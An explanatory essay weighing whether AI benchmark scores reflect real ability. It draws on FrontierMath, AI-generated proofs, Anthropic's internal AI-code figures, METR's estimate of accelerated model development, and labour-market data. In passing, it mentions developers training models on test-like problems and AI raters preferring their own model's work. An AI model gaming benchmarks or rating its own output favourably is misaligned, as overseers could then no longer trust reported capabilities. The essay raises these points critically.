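Some work doesn't depend on a user in this way. Mathematics is an example, because a proof can be correct even if the person who asked for it doesn't understand it. Mathematics also provides the best evidence that rising scores can reflect rising ability.

In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The scores alone do not rule out the possibility that developers had trained their models on very similar problems.

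Open problems are a good check on that suspicion, because their answers can't be in the training data. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no method can do it in substantially fewer. Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. A model that only reproduced the prevailing opinion would have looked for the wrong result. Outside researchers have since proved the faster method independently.

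These proofs support the predictive validity of mathematics benchmarks. Results on famous open problems followed the higher scores within months, which would be unexpected if models had only learned the style of the tests. A proof also either succeeds or fails, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how much ability the rise from 5% to 97.6% represents.

The support is limited even within mathematics. Developers announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list the failures, so the proofs show what AI can achieve at its best but not how often it succeeds. A saturated benchmark also can't show which leading model will solve the next open problem.

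Other fields lack two advantages that helped in mathematics. First, the test closely resembles the target. Benchmark problems and open problems are both precise questions that come with everything the solver needs, whereas a patient's first message often omits the important symptom. Second, correct answers are easy to recognise. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can check every proof. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A patient who received 300 diagnoses, three of them correct, would be no better off, because there would be no way to tell which were right.

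Reliable checking also helps during reinforcement learning, which gives some reason to expect similar progress in programming and in the parts of science where a computation settles the question. There is much less reason to expect such progress in management or teaching. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the remaining Tier 4 problems, completed none of Epoch AI's own office tasks to the standard required of employees.

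### AI at work inside Anthropic

AI companies are the heaviest users of their own models, and several publish figures on that use. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Claude was then writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's account of the report (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports that the share was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

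Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) tried to work out what it implies for research, in a note with which some colleagues disagree. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output grows by a factor *M* while everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives this gain in a researcher's output:

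U = M^β

With *M* = 8 and half of the time spent on coding, U is √8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Changing that assumption has little effect on U. If code is nearly useless without the other work, researchers move time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code requires AI to make coding more than 20 times as fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough to produce the same amount of code.

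That stability is a coincidence of the number 8. Applying Kwa's formulas to the newer figure of 45 gives a much wider range.

| How well code substitutes for other research work | Gain in a researcher's output if code grew 8-fold | Gain if code grew 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| Well (elasticity of 2) | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

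All of these gains shrink if the new code is worth less per line. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa assumes a factor of 1.83 at Anthropic, and that AI helps less with the most important code, which lowers the estimated gain from 2.8 to about two. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate display of a project's schedule. Engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive between one quarter and the next, so the jump from 8 to 45 probably consists largely of such code, unless Anthropic changed how it counts.

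Anthropic has since proposed a measure that doesn't rely on counting lines. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a page on its website, includes the share of AI research and development that AI does itself. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carry out each type, and a separate copy of Claude used Epoch AI's scale to rate how far AI had automated it.

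By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The ratings come from the company's own model, and Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work to better human work. A rating scale with only a few levels can also make steady improvement look sudden. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it by August. Even an accurate figure of 26% would not show how much faster research goes, because the remaining work may limit the overall pace.

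Choosing what to try next could be part of that remaining work. The Next Web describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to infer AI's effect on Anthropic's progress from the company's records, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI to compare it with. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

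In the published part of its argument, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

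The first step is better supported than the second, but it still depends on which models METR includes. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, so a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and with public models alone one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

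EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the second step, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. In informal polls, some staff estimated that AI was speeding them up by as much as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had also objected to the sample size and wording of an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

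METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that a member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. Even so, a review by outsiders who have seen internal data and were free to reach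 an unwelcome conclusion is better evidence than a company's own announcement.

METR's estimate is also narrower than some reports suggested. It concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and METR regards the connection to wider abilities as uncertain. AP (2026), by contrast, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

To double the rate of progress, researchers would have to get much more than twice as much done, because progress also depends on computing power. How much more is disputed. Kwa cites a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt under which they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see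 the removed evidence. The figure of ten roughly agrees with the highest staff estimates, but both numbers are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

### Adoption, jobs and output

If AI is helping companies such as Anthropic this much, one might expect to see large effects across the economy. But economic data combine what a model can do with how much people use it. As a rough formula, the share of working time that AI saves is:

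share of work it could help with × share of that work for which people use it × time saved when they do

Suppose AI could help with 40% of a company's work, staff use it for a quarter of that work, and it cuts the time those tasks take by 30%. The company saves 3% of its working time. A better model that could help with 60% of the work would raise the saving to 4.5% if staff still used it for a quarter of the suitable work. If staff used the old model for three-quarters of the suitable work, the saving would be 9%, a larger gain without any progress in AI.

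The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of AI agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, judging by what similar freelance jobs pay. Either increase could have happened because models improved or because people learned what the models could already do.

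Usage records can also support a specific benchmark. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the model succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which is the pattern behind METR's time horizon. But people tend to give a model tasks they expect it to complete. As they gain confidence, they may give it harder ones, so its success rate in use could stay flat or even fall while its ability rises.

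Employment figures are less direct evidence of what a model can do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number of workers has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

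Something other than AI must explain the Canadian decline in jobs that AI hardly touches, and the same cause could be affecting exposed jobs. Interest rates, for example, rose sharply in 2022. The American and French gaps between more and less exposed jobs are harder to explain this way, though exposed industries may also be more sensitive to interest rates. Even if AI did cause the gaps, they would not measure its ability. An employer can stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, while another can keep all its juniors because it has found more work for people who use AI.

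Economists call the contrast between impressive technology and modest economic effects a productivity paradox. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI attribute the current one mainly to faults in the benchmarks. Designers usually set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from older ones, so a model may score much higher than its predecessors and still fall well short of a competent employee. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

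Another reason is that a report meeting 65% of an employer's requirements still needs a person to find and fix the other 35%, so most of the saving comes only when a model can complete the whole task. Hong and colleagues therefore expect the economic effect to grow as models reach that point on more tasks, as they already have with Epoch AI's basic charts.

These reasons all concern what models can do, but slow adoption would produce the same contrast even if every benchmark were perfect, because companies have to buy the tools, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. For example, pupils in the Tennessee schools seldom used their AI tutor, and a more capable model would help them little unless they used it more often. To tell the two explanations apart, economists could count how many employers have handed over the tasks that AI already completes to their standard.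 If few have, adoption is the main obstacle, but if most have and output has still barely risen, those tasks were a small part of the work.
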